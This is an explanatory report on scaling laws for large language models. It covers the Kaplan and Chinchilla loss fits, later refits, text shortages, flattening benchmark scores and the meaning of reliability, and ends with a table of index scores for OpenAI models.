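# Diminishing returns from scaling data centres for large language models: does reliability keep pace with cost?

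## What do scaling, reliability and diminishing returns mean?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. A chatbot writes an answer by picking a likely piece, adding it to the passage and predicting again. Scaling means making the model larger, training it on more text and using more computation. Developers do this because they expect better predictions to make the program more useful, and so far they have. It is harder to tell whether the improvement keeps pace with the price, partly because people use both "reliability" and "diminishing returns" to mean several things.

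### Tokens, parameters, loss and compute

The pieces of text are called tokens. Common words are single tokens, while rare words are split into fragments. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained a family of models on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Their training data contained 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, which is about 1.4 tokens per word.

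Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. The largest model in that family had 1.5 billion of them, excluding those that encode the vocabulary. Parameters start out random, so the model's first predictions are useless. Training runs real text through the model, compares each prediction with the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable, repeating the process billions of times.

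Loss measures how badly a model predicts text outside its training data. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all tokens. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% on the right token, and a loss of 2 to about 14%. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, called the irreducible loss, because text is not fully predictable. For example, "My sister's name is" could continue with Anna or Ruth. A better model can only remove the rest, which is called the reducible loss.

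Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have no bearing on whether an answer is right. In "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the truth of the sentence depends on its last word. A model can therefore lower its loss by predicting commas better, without giving more correct answers.

Compute is the amount of calculation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Kaplan and colleagues' rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each training token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2025, nearly a million times as much, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare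 and colleagues, 2026).

### What a data centre supplies

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing for AI, calculates in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that a 2024 iPad Pro would need some 400,000 years to train Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. A data centre does this in months by running many thousands of chips in parallel, and it provides the fast links, electricity and cooling they need. The chips exchange data constantly, so engineers pack them tightly. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 chips in a cabinet a little over two metres tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Air cannot carry off that much heat, so liquid coolant has to flow through plates mounted on the chips.

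Companies use this machinery for three kinds of work. Pretraining is the next-token training described above, and it occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, often mathematics or programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Inference means running the finished model for its users. Each token takes roughly a third of the computation it took in training, because the model is no longer being adjusted, but every answer requires new computation. The amount grows when a model writes out a long chain of intermediate reasoning before it replies. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra inference compute, and less from size alone.

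A data-centre budget is a poor guide to the size of a training run, and doubling it does not necessarily double the compute used to train the next model. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's compute for 2025 was split about evenly between inference and research and development. Epoch AI also found that final training runs took only a small share of research and development spending on compute at three companies, including OpenAI. Much of the rest goes on experiments.

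### Power laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to model size, data or compute. The usual form is a power law, in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives it as

$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is compute, $L_{\infty}$ is the irreducible loss, $A$ is a constant and $\alpha$ is the scaling exponent. Multiply compute by ten, and the reducible loss shrinks by the same percentage wherever you start. With an irreducible loss of 1.5 and an exponent of about 0.097 (both invented for the example), each tenfold increase removes a fifth of the reducible loss:

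| Compute (units) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Drop from row above | Drop per extra unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.50 | | |
| 10 | 0.80 | 2.30 | 0.20 | 0.022 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 2.14 | 0.16 | 0.0018 |
| 1,000 | 0.51 | 2.01 | 0.13 | 0.00014 |

Halving the reducible loss on this curve takes about 1,300 times the compute. Exponents fitted to real models are also small. In the fits by Kaplan and colleagues, doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%.

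A curve of this kind describes past training runs and is not guaranteed to continue. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats it as a local empirical model whose slope can differ from one regime to another. Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening at the upper end of their range, but noted that the trend had to flatten before the loss reached zero.

### From a hunch to an investment plan

The belief in scale predates the scaling curves. MacKenzie (2026), in *AI's Scale*, traces it to 2012, when an image-recognition network running on two graphics chips in a student's bedroom easily beat its conventional rivals. OpenAI's founders adopted the belief, and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called their faith in it close to "religious". The 2020 paper, written largely by OpenAI researchers, provided a formula for predicting how much the loss would fall as spending rose. Developers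 then raised the compute used for their leading models four- or fivefold a year. Reports of slowing progress in late 2024 did not stop the spending. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, which Epoch AI puts at roughly triple its 2025 budget.

### Three claims called "diminishing returns"

"Diminishing returns" from scaling may mean only that each extra unit of compute yields a smaller improvement than the one before, as the last column of the table shows. Power laws have implied this from the start, so it is not by itself evidence that anything has changed.

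A stronger claim is that progress has fallen short of the curve, so that a model trained with 100 units has a loss of 2.20 instead of the predicted 2.14. The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* that "diminishing returns" should mean this shortfall.

In the investor's sense, diminishing returns means that the benefit of scaling is worth less than it costs. A loss curve can't establish this because it doesn't measure either in money.

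Suppose a company in the table's hypothetical example has trained a model with 10 units of compute and now pays $90 million for 90 more. The new model reaches a loss of 2.14, exactly as the formula predicted, although each added unit reduced the loss by only about a twelfth as much as a unit did in the previous round. Suppose also that the old model made slightly too many mistakes to check insurance claims, that the new one makes few enough, and that insurers pay $200 million for the service. The company has more than doubled its money despite the lower return per unit of compute. If the insurers pay only $40 million, the same model is a bad investment. If the loss had been 2.20 and the insurers had still paid $200 million, the scaling law would have failed but the investment would have been fine.

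Altman takes the optimistic side of this example in *Three Observations*, a blog post of February 2025, which describes a model's intelligence as roughly the logarithm of the resources that go into it. MacKenzie is right to stress the word "log", because it means that each further dollar buys less. Returns in the table diminish slightly faster than that. On a logarithmic curve every tenfold increase brings the same gain, whereas in the table the gain shrinks from 0.20 to 0.16 to 0.13. But Altman also claims that the economic value of steady gains in intelligence grows faster than exponentially, and sees no reason for investment to stop. The two statements are compatible, as the insurers show, but the post doesn't measure that value. Its main figure, a fall of about 150-fold in the price per token between two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, concerns what a given ability costs to use.

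More cautious writers also blur the claims together. Under the heading of diminishing economic returns, Bengio and colleagues group the need for ever-larger investments to sustain the same rate of improvement with the risk that those investments will not bring in enough revenue. A power law makes the growing need nearly certain, whereas the revenue depends on customers and on how far they can trust what they are buying.

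### Four meanings of reliability

The most common measure of that trust is the success rate, the share of tasks that a system completes correctly. Most tests of AI agents, which are models connected to tools so they can do multi-step tasks, report the average success rate and little else. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) argues that this average does not show whether an agent fails on particular tasks or at random.

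Two agents with the same success rate can differ in how consistent they are between runs. Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks many times, and both succeed in 80% of attempts. The steady agent always completes the same eight tasks and always fails the other two, while the erratic agent completes each task in 80% of its runs. Users of the steady agent soon learn which two tasks to do themselves, but users of the erratic agent have to check everything. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by scoring each task as $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of runs that succeed, and averaging over the tasks. The steady agent scores 1 and the erratic agent 0.36. An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, so the score means little without the success rate.

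Factual accuracy concerns whether statements are true. An agent can complete a report as its user asked and still cite a book that does not exist. Researchers call a falsehood presented as fact a hallucination. A count of correct answers leaves out the harm done by wrong ones. If two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly, but one guesses wrongly on the other 40 while the other responds "I don't know", their scores are equal even though the model that guesses does far more damage.

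Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its results. When a well-calibrated model reports 80% confidence, it is right 80% of the time. A model that reports 90% confidence on a hundred answers and gets 70 right is overconfident by 20 points, and a user who relies on its confidence to decide what to check will check too little. But a model that reports 70% confidence on every answer and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't help a user tell which answers are wrong. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure whether a model's confidence is higher when it succeeds than when it fails.

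Engineers often define reliability more broadly than this. The survey *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists six dimensions, including how well performance holds up when a request is rephrased or a tool fails. It stresses that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic.

Rabanser and colleagues hold that reliability, as they define it, is independent of raw capability, so a more capable model is not necessarily more dependable. This is clearly possible for calibration, since a model can be right half the time and report 50% confidence. Consistency, however, is not independent of capability when success rates are very high. An agent with an average success rate of 99% cannot score below 0.96 on their formula, because its results have almost no room to vary. In the middle of the range, where the steady and erratic agents both succeed 80% of the time, the success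 rate is a poor guide to consistency.

Most evidence on reliability comes from comparing successive commercial models, which does not isolate the effect of scale. Kaplan and colleagues could isolate it because they trained many models in much the same way and varied their size, data and compute. Commercial developers may change the data, the reinforcement learning and the inference compute all at once between releases. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. GPT-5 still does better on a range of tests, so comparing the two by training compute alone would wrongly suggest that scale makes models worse.

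## How fast does loss fall as compute grows?

Nearly all the evidence on loss comes from families of models trained with the same recipe, which isolates the effect of scale. But most of these models are small, so estimates of loss at the sizes companies pay for rely on extrapolation.

### The curves of 2020

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They measured how the loss responded to more of each resource when that resource was the limiting one. The scaling exponent was 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for text, and 0.050 for compute spent on the best model size for each budget. Changing the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent.

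Their compute law is

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

where $C_c$ is a constant. To halve the loss you have to multiply compute by $2^{1/0.050} = 2^{20}$, which is about a million. Halving it with parameters alone takes about 9,000 times as many, and with text alone about 1,500 times as much.

The formula behind the figure of a million has no term for irreducible loss, so it must fail at some point. Kaplan and colleagues estimated where by comparing two of their own laws. Compute-efficient training, as they understood it, used so little extra text that the compute law would eventually predict a lower loss than the data law allowed. The two laws meet at a loss of about 1.7 and roughly 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that 1.7 was a rough estimate of the irreducible loss.

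Their compute law gives a loss of 2.66 at 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A million times more compute would halve that to 1.33, which is well below the floor they proposed. The million-fold figure follows correctly from the formula, but they expected the formula to fail before loss fell that far.

They also advised developers to use extra compute mainly to make models larger. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model about 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Large models of the next two years followed this pattern. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and each was trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

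### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that these models were far too large for the compute used to train them. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens.

Part of the disagreement with the 2020 results came from the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers lower it towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every length of training, so their losses for short training came from the middle of longer runs, before the rate had come down. Those losses were too high, which made training on less text look worse than it is. Many of the 2020 models also had fewer than 100 million parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the curve bends slightly, so results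 from very small models don't reliably predict those of large ones.

They fitted all their runs with one formula:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $E$ is the irreducible loss. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. $A$ and $B$ set how large these terms are, and the exponents $a$ and $b$ set how quickly they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. The published constants are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $a = 0.34$ and $b = 0.28$.

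For Gopher, the formula gives a size penalty of 0.05 and a text penalty of 0.25, so most of its reducible loss came from too little training text. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens needs about the same compute, but its penalties are 0.08 and 0.16, so its reducible loss is about a fifth lower.

Hoffmann and colleagues built that model and called it Chinchilla. It had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large collection of test texts, and scored 67.6% against 60.0% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The comparison is imperfect because they also changed the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and slightly changed how they split text into tokens. In a smaller but stricter test, they trained two models with the same proportions, using 10²¹ FLOP for each. The 2.8-billion-parameter model, the best size according to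 their own results, performed better than the 4.7-billion-parameter model, the best size according to the 2020 law.

### Splitting a budget between size and text

At six operations per parameter per token, a budget of $C$ fixes the product of size and text: $C = 6ND$. A larger model has to make do with less text. To find the best split, substitute $D = C/(6N)$ into the loss formula and set the derivative with respect to $N$ to zero. The result is

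$$\frac{aA}{N^{a}} = \frac{bB}{D^{b}}$$

At the best split, in other words, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more text. If one of them helped more, you could do better by shifting compute towards it. Solving for each quantity gives

$$N_{\text{opt}} = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{b}{a+b}}, \qquad D_{\text{opt}} = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{a}{a+b}}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{aA}{bB}\right)^{\frac{1}{a+b}}$$

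With the published constants, model size should grow as compute to the power 0.45 and the amount of training text as compute to the power 0.55. Two other methods in the same paper give values within 0.01 of 0.50 for both powers. Under all three methods, a developer should increase model size and training text at roughly the same rate.

Now put the best split back into the loss formula. Both penalties shrink as the same power of compute, which leaves

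$$L_{\text{opt}}(C) = E + K\,C^{-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{ab}{a+b}$$

where $K$ is a constant. This has the form of the power law in the opening section, and $\alpha$ is its scaling exponent. For $a = 0.34$ and $b = 0.28$, it is 0.0952/0.62, or about 0.154.

Halving the reducible loss therefore takes about 91 times the compute ($2^{1/0.154}$). Halving the size penalty takes 7.7 times the parameters, halving the text penalty takes 11.9 times the tokens, and 7.7 × 11.9 is about 91. With five times the compute, a model can be 2.1 times as large and train on 2.4 times as much text, which lowers the reducible loss by about 22%.

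These exponents are measurements, and better methods might raise them. Hoffmann and colleagues cite theory for simpler cases, where both exponents would be 0.5. The compute exponent would then be 0.25, and halving the reducible loss would take only 16 times the compute.

### Why 91 and not a million?

The two figures describe different quantities. The million is for halving the whole loss, and the 91 is for halving only the part above the floor. Chinchilla's loss is about 1.94 on the published constants, of which 1.69 is irreducible. No amount of compute could halve it. The table starts from Chinchilla and compares the two laws:

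| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Reducible loss, 2022 law | Total loss, 2022 law | Fall in total loss, 2022 law | Fall in total loss, 2020 law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.247 | 1.94 | | |
| 5 | 0.193 | 1.88 | 3% | 8% |
| 91 | 0.123 | 1.81 | 6% | 20% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.030 | 1.72 | 11% | 50% |

The law that gives the figure of a million predicts a larger fall in total loss than the other law at every budget in the table, because it sets no minimum below which loss cannot fall.

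The laws roughly agree in the range covered by the 2020 experiments. Under the Chinchilla law, each 1% of extra compute lowers the total loss by 0.154% multiplied by the share of the loss that is reducible. At a loss of 2.5, that share is about a third, which gives an effective exponent of 0.05, the value Kaplan and colleagues measured. The match is approximate because the two teams used different texts and different tokens. At the loss Chinchilla itself reached, the share is only 13% and the effective exponent falls to 0.02. A power law with a constant exponent, fitted to the early part of this curve, would therefore fit that part very well but overestimate later gains.

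Kaplan and colleagues gave a good reason to prefer the reducible part of the loss to the total. Suppose someone adds a string of random characters to every test passage. Every model's loss rises by the same amount, since nobody can predict random characters, but no model has become worse at language. Each improvement is now a smaller percentage of total loss, although the reducible part has not changed. Neither measure is an error rate, however, so we can't use either to determine how reliable a model can become.

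### How firm are the constants?

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 245 of the runs from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot to within about 0.01. The formula's published constants did not fit the recovered data.

One cause was rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the text penalty by about 13% for a typical run. The other was a fitting mistake, which one of the lead authors confirmed. The original team had averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them, so the fitting program stopped before it found the best constants. This mistake also explains why the paper's formula method gave an implausibly narrow interval for the growth rate for model size, between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that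 an interval so narrow would have needed about 600,000 training runs.

They refitted the formula to 240 of the recovered runs, leaving out five with extremely little text for their size:

| | 2022 fit | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss $E$ | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| $A$ | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| $B$ | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| Parameter exponent $a$ | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| Data exponent $b$ | 0.28 | 0.366 |
| Resulting compute exponent | 0.154 | 0.178 |
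| Compute needed to halve reducible loss | 91 times | 49 times |
| Reducible loss at Chinchilla's size and text | 0.25 | 0.16 |

Under the refit, halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute, down from 91. But the refit also raises the estimated loss floor, so there is less loss left to remove. Starting from Chinchilla, 91 times the compute lowers the loss by 0.12 with the old constants and by 0.09 with the new ones. The 49 is uncertain because the standard error on each exponent is about 0.02. Moving both exponents by one standard error in the same direction gives a range of about 40 to 60.

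The refit strengthened the advice on how to split a compute budget between parameters and training tokens. The 2022 formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, but Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 20. The refit gives about 20, in line with their other two methods.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, then found that the parameter counts stated for all 50 models in the 2022 paper differ from those a standard formula gives for the models' listed dimensions, in one case by 15.2%. Refitting with either set of counts made no meaningful difference to the constants or to the 20-to-1 ratio.

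They also deliberately altered the model sizes to test the result. Multiplying every size by the same factor left the exponents unchanged, but adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters changed them. At the extremes, where the shift was almost as large as the smallest model, the parameter exponent ranged from 0.199 to 0.481. With the data exponent from the refit, halving the reducible loss would then take between 28 and 217 times as much compute. This kind of error can easily happen, because researchers disagree about whether to count the parameters that encode the vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a study in which including them raised the parameter exponent from 0.135 to 0.366.

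Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, fitted a much smaller compute exponent, 0.091, to a newer family of models trained at Meta with 20 tokens per parameter. At that exponent, halving the reducible loss takes about 2,000 times the compute. But their fit also counts more of the loss as reducible, about 1.4 at 10²¹ FLOP against 0.64 on the 2022 constants. Over the range measured so far, a low floor with a slow decline can look much like a high floor with a fast one. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) examines the general problem, in which quite different constants describe the same runs almost equally well. The 91-fold figure from the 2022 constants is therefore best read as one fit's estimate, which means little without that fit's floor.

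The power law may not be the best shape for the curve. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted formulas to the recovered Chinchilla runs with up to 4 billion parameters, then used them to predict the loss of the larger runs. The power law's predictions were off by 1.34% on average, while those of a formula that allows extra curvature were off by 0.79%. The largest model had only about 16 billion parameters, so this was a short extrapolation.

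Small errors in the fit cost developers little when they choose a model size. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed that fitting a parabola to the losses at each compute budget, and taking its lowest point as the best size, gives biased results even on artificial data without noise. On the published data for Meta's Llama 3, this bias would waste $1.4 million, or about 6.5% of a training budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

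Developers deliberately depart from the 20-to-1 ratio by far more than that. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio is best only for minimising loss at a fixed training budget. It lists the smallest Llama 3 model, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, at about 1,875 tokens per parameter. According to the 2024 refit, a model with 34 billion parameters trained on 650 billion tokens would reach the same loss with less than a fifth of the training compute, but would need about four times as much compute to generate each token. The estimate is rough, since Meta used different text, but it shows why a company with many users might use extra training compute to get a model that takes less compute to run.

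### Forecasting runs far beyond the fit

A scaling law is useful to an investor only if it holds for models that nobody has trained yet. The Delphi suite, an open family of models built to one recipe, provides a good test. The Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, a page released with one of the smaller models, reports that the team registered a loss forecast in advance for its largest run (25 billion parameters, 600 billion tokens and 10²³ FLOP). The forecast was based on models trained with about 300 times less compute, and it came within 0.2% of the final loss. The loss would fall by about 18% between those two budgets under the 2022 constants, so the error was tiny compared with the expected change.

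This success depended on more than the formula. *Meta Models* (2026) fitted the plain Chinchilla law to the same 81 small Delphi runs and tested it on the seven larger ones. The law's predictions were off by 0.149 on average, about eight times the Marin team's own forecast error of 0.018. At Chinchilla's scale, five times the compute lowers the loss by only about 0.05. Losses on different texts aren't strictly comparable, but an error of 0.149 is large enough to mislead someone deciding whether to pay for the next model.

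When the jump in scale is smaller, forecasts can cover an entire training run. Bu and colleagues used models of 1.2 to 4.2 billion parameters to predict the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model throughout its training, with an error below 0.5%. A developer could use such a forecast to notice early that an expensive run is going wrong.

Task scores are much harder to forecast than loss. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi models to predict results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The largest model solved 25.9% of them. Models trained with less than 10²² FLOP solved between 0.5% and 2%, which leaves almost no trend to extrapolate. A standard curve fitted to models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP underpredicted the largest model's score by 13 percentage points. Including models of up to 10²² FLOP, a tenth of the largest model's compute, only reduced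 the error to 12 points, nearly half of the actual score.

They solved this by making the test easier by degrees. While a small model writes its answer, a stronger model that has seen the worked solution influences the choice of each token, by an amount the researchers can adjust. With enough help, even weak models solve some problems, and their scores rise smoothly with both help and compute. The researchers fitted one formula for the score to both, then set the help to zero to predict how the target model would do unaided. Using only models with up to 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of the target's compute, their prediction was within 3 points of the real score.

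At most budgets, the method needs several training runs that differ only in their random starting values. Its average error over nine choices of which models to fit was 3.3 points with these repeated runs, compared with 10.2 points with a single run at each budget.

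## Where do the returns flatten?

The Chinchilla law assumes that developers can find more training text when they want it. When the text runs out, loss no longer falls as the law predicts, however much compute they buy. Returns can also seem to flatten because a test has a maximum score, or because a new model falls short of expectations. Controlled experiments isolate the effect of scarce text fairly well, but test scores and commercial releases reflect changes in method as well as scale, so they need more careful interpretation.

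### Running out of text

If DeepMind had kept Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens and spent 91 times the compute on a larger model, the reducible loss would have fallen 27%, from 0.247 to 0.181, based on the constants published in 2022. Using the same compute for a balanced increase in model size and text would have halved it. With only 1.4 trillion tokens, no model of any size could get the reducible loss below 0.163, the part caused by limited text. A shortage of text therefore adds a second floor above the irreducible loss, though fresh text can lower it.

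Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI expected in 2022 that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026. Their 2024 revision, *Will We Run Out of Data?*, estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If trends at the time continued, the largest training sets would reach that size between 2026 and 2032. The projected date moved later because, in experiments, carefully filtered web pages worked as well as curated sources and models gained from training on the same text several times, and the 300 trillion figure already allows for both.

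A rough calculation gives a similar date. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens suit a model with 15 trillion parameters, which needs 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is 270 times the 10²⁶ FLOP that the largest runs had probably passed by 2025. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth of training compute for leading models at fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a run of this size would come about three and a half years after 2025. Companies that train smaller models on more text to save on inference would reach the limit more than a year earlier if they used 200 tokens per parameter, because they would need a tenth of the compute.

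### Repeating text and making more

The cheapest response to a shortage is to use the same text again. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured what this costs in about 400 training runs, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. Four passes over the same text gave almost the same loss as an equal amount of new text. After that, each pass added less. Their fit converts repeated text into the amount of fresh text that would have been worth as much:

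$$D' = U\left[1 + r\left(1 - e^{-(k-1)/r}\right)\right]$$

$U$ is the number of different tokens, $k$ is the number of passes, and $r$ is a fitted constant of about 15.4.

| Passes over the text | Equivalent fresh text, as a multiple of $U$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 15.2 |
| Unlimited | 16.4 |

For a model of a given size, forty passes over the same text take ten times the compute of four passes but are worth only about four times as much text. On the 2022 constants, halving the text penalty takes 11.9 times as many tokens, so even endless repetition could do little more than halve it.

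That ceiling applies to one way of training, however. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how low the loss could go with 200 million tokens and unlimited compute. With the usual settings, extra passes over the data and larger models eventually raised the loss, because the models memorised their training text. The researchers fixed this by increasing weight decay, a penalty that pulls parameters towards zero. The best setting was about 30 times the standard one. Loss then fell smoothly as the models grew, towards a floor that the researchers could estimate.

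They lowered that floor by training several models separately and averaging their predictions. With everything combined, the estimated floor matched a loss that the ordinary recipe would have needed 5.17 times as much text to reach. Running many models for every answer would be expensive, but they trained a single model, an eighth of the group's size, to imitate the group, and it kept 83% of the benefit from averaging. Their fits predict that the saving persists with more text, but this is a long extrapolation, because 200 million tokens is about a millionth of the public stock.

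Developers can also have a model write new training text. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models to compare ways of doing this. Models trained only on web pages that another model had rephrased learned no faster than models trained on the originals. With a mixture of one third rephrased and two thirds original text, models reached the same loss five to ten times faster when there was plenty of data. Models trained only on synthetic text in the style of a textbook had a notably higher loss on many subjects. Synthetic text of this kind extends the supply of human writing but does not replace it, since the best mixture is still mostly human writing.

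All three experiments kept the rest of the training setup fixed or changed it deliberately, so they show the effect of data itself. Their results make it unlikely that progress would stop suddenly at 300 trillion tokens. But repetition, averaging and rewriting all take extra compute, so when text is scarce, each further improvement costs more even where it is still possible.

### Tests with a maximum score

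Scores can flatten even when nothing is in short supply. In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) plotted the training compute of well-known models against their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. The December 2025 essay concludes that each tenfold increase in compute now adds only 1 to 2 percentage points, and that scale alone is no longer a path to human-level AI.

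The curve has less support than the chart suggests, because Shukla anchored it to only two models, Llama 3 70B at about 10²⁴ FLOP and Claude 4.1 at about 10²⁵. The first figure looks too low. Meta trained the Llama model on some 15 trillion tokens, and the usual six operations per parameter per token give 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Anthropic hasn't published the second figure. If the corrected Llama figure is right and the Claude figure stands, the two models differ in compute by less than a factor of two, so a line between them provides almost no evidence about the effect of a tenfold increase.

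Shukla also used the wrong exponent for compute. The value, 0.34, comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, but in their law it is the exponent for the number of parameters. The exponent for compute is 0.154.

Even by the essay's own figures, a gain of 1 to 2 points per tenfold increase in compute applies to only one stretch of the curve. The gain is about 12 points at 10²⁵ FLOP, 3 points at 10²⁶, and less than one beyond 10²⁷. The models also come from different companies and years, so the chart can't separate the effect of compute from the effects of better data and training. Shukla suggests something similar about the early models that beat the curve.

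The larger problem is inferring diminishing returns from a flattening score, since any score capped at 100% has to flatten as it gets close, whatever happens to the model. Going from 90% to 95% halves the errors, from 100 to 50 in every 1,000 answers. Shukla estimates that this takes 5.6 times the compute and treats it as a poor return because the score rises by only five points.

If every further 5.6-fold increase halved the errors again, the score would rise from 95% to 97.5% and then to 98.75%, so the gains would shrink from 5 points to 2.5 and then to 1.25. A chart of scores would appear to flatten, even though errors would be falling by the same proportion each time, and much faster than reducible loss falls in the Chinchilla law.

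Shukla's curve instead levels off near 95%, which would permanently leave about five errors in every hundred answers. If that ceiling were real, it would matter a great deal, but two anchor points are too few to locate it. Errors in the test's answer key may also explain part of any ceiling, because they cause some correct answers to be marked wrong.

Harder tests show whether models have stopped improving or have merely run out of questions they get wrong. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions written by specialists. This rules out a general standstill, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from scale, because developers also changed their methods that year.

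### The reports of 2024 and GPT-4.5

In November 2024 The Information, Bloomberg and Reuters reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were getting disappointing results from their next large models. Tech Brew's *Top AI models may have hit a wall* summarised the reported reasons: developers had nearly run out of human-written text, costs were rising faster than results, and energy shortages had delayed training. Sophie Lebrecht of the Allen Institute for AI told Tech Brew that performance from pretraining was levelling off, but that there was plenty of room for improvement in the training that follows.

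The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had predicted in 2022 that scaling would hit a wall, regarded the matter as settled. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) concluded that pure scaling had failed to produce general intelligence and had left unreliability and hallucinations unsolved. He pointed to Grok 3, which Elon Musk said had 15 times the compute of Grok 2. When Marcus used it, the model confidently described an earthquake in Montana that never happened.

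The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids a ceiling by combining results from more than three dozen tests, with at least four for each model, so that harder tests can still distinguish models that score near the maximum on easier ones. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Grok 2 scores 131 and Grok 3 scores 139. Grok 3 was therefore considerably better than its predecessor on this index, but it still invented an earthquake. A single example cannot show whether such errors had become rarer.

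OpenAI released GPT-4.5, the model the press had called Orion, eight days after Marcus's article. Altman warned that it would not "crush benchmarks". Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, estimated that its pretraining used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4's, and found it slightly better at everything in ways that were hard to point to. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens, thirty times its price for GPT-4o, and within two months announced that it would withdraw the model from its API.

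| Model | Release | Writes out reasoning first? | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 126.2 |
| GPT-4o (third version) | November 2024 | No | 129.4 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | No | 137.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | No | 137.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | 150.0 |

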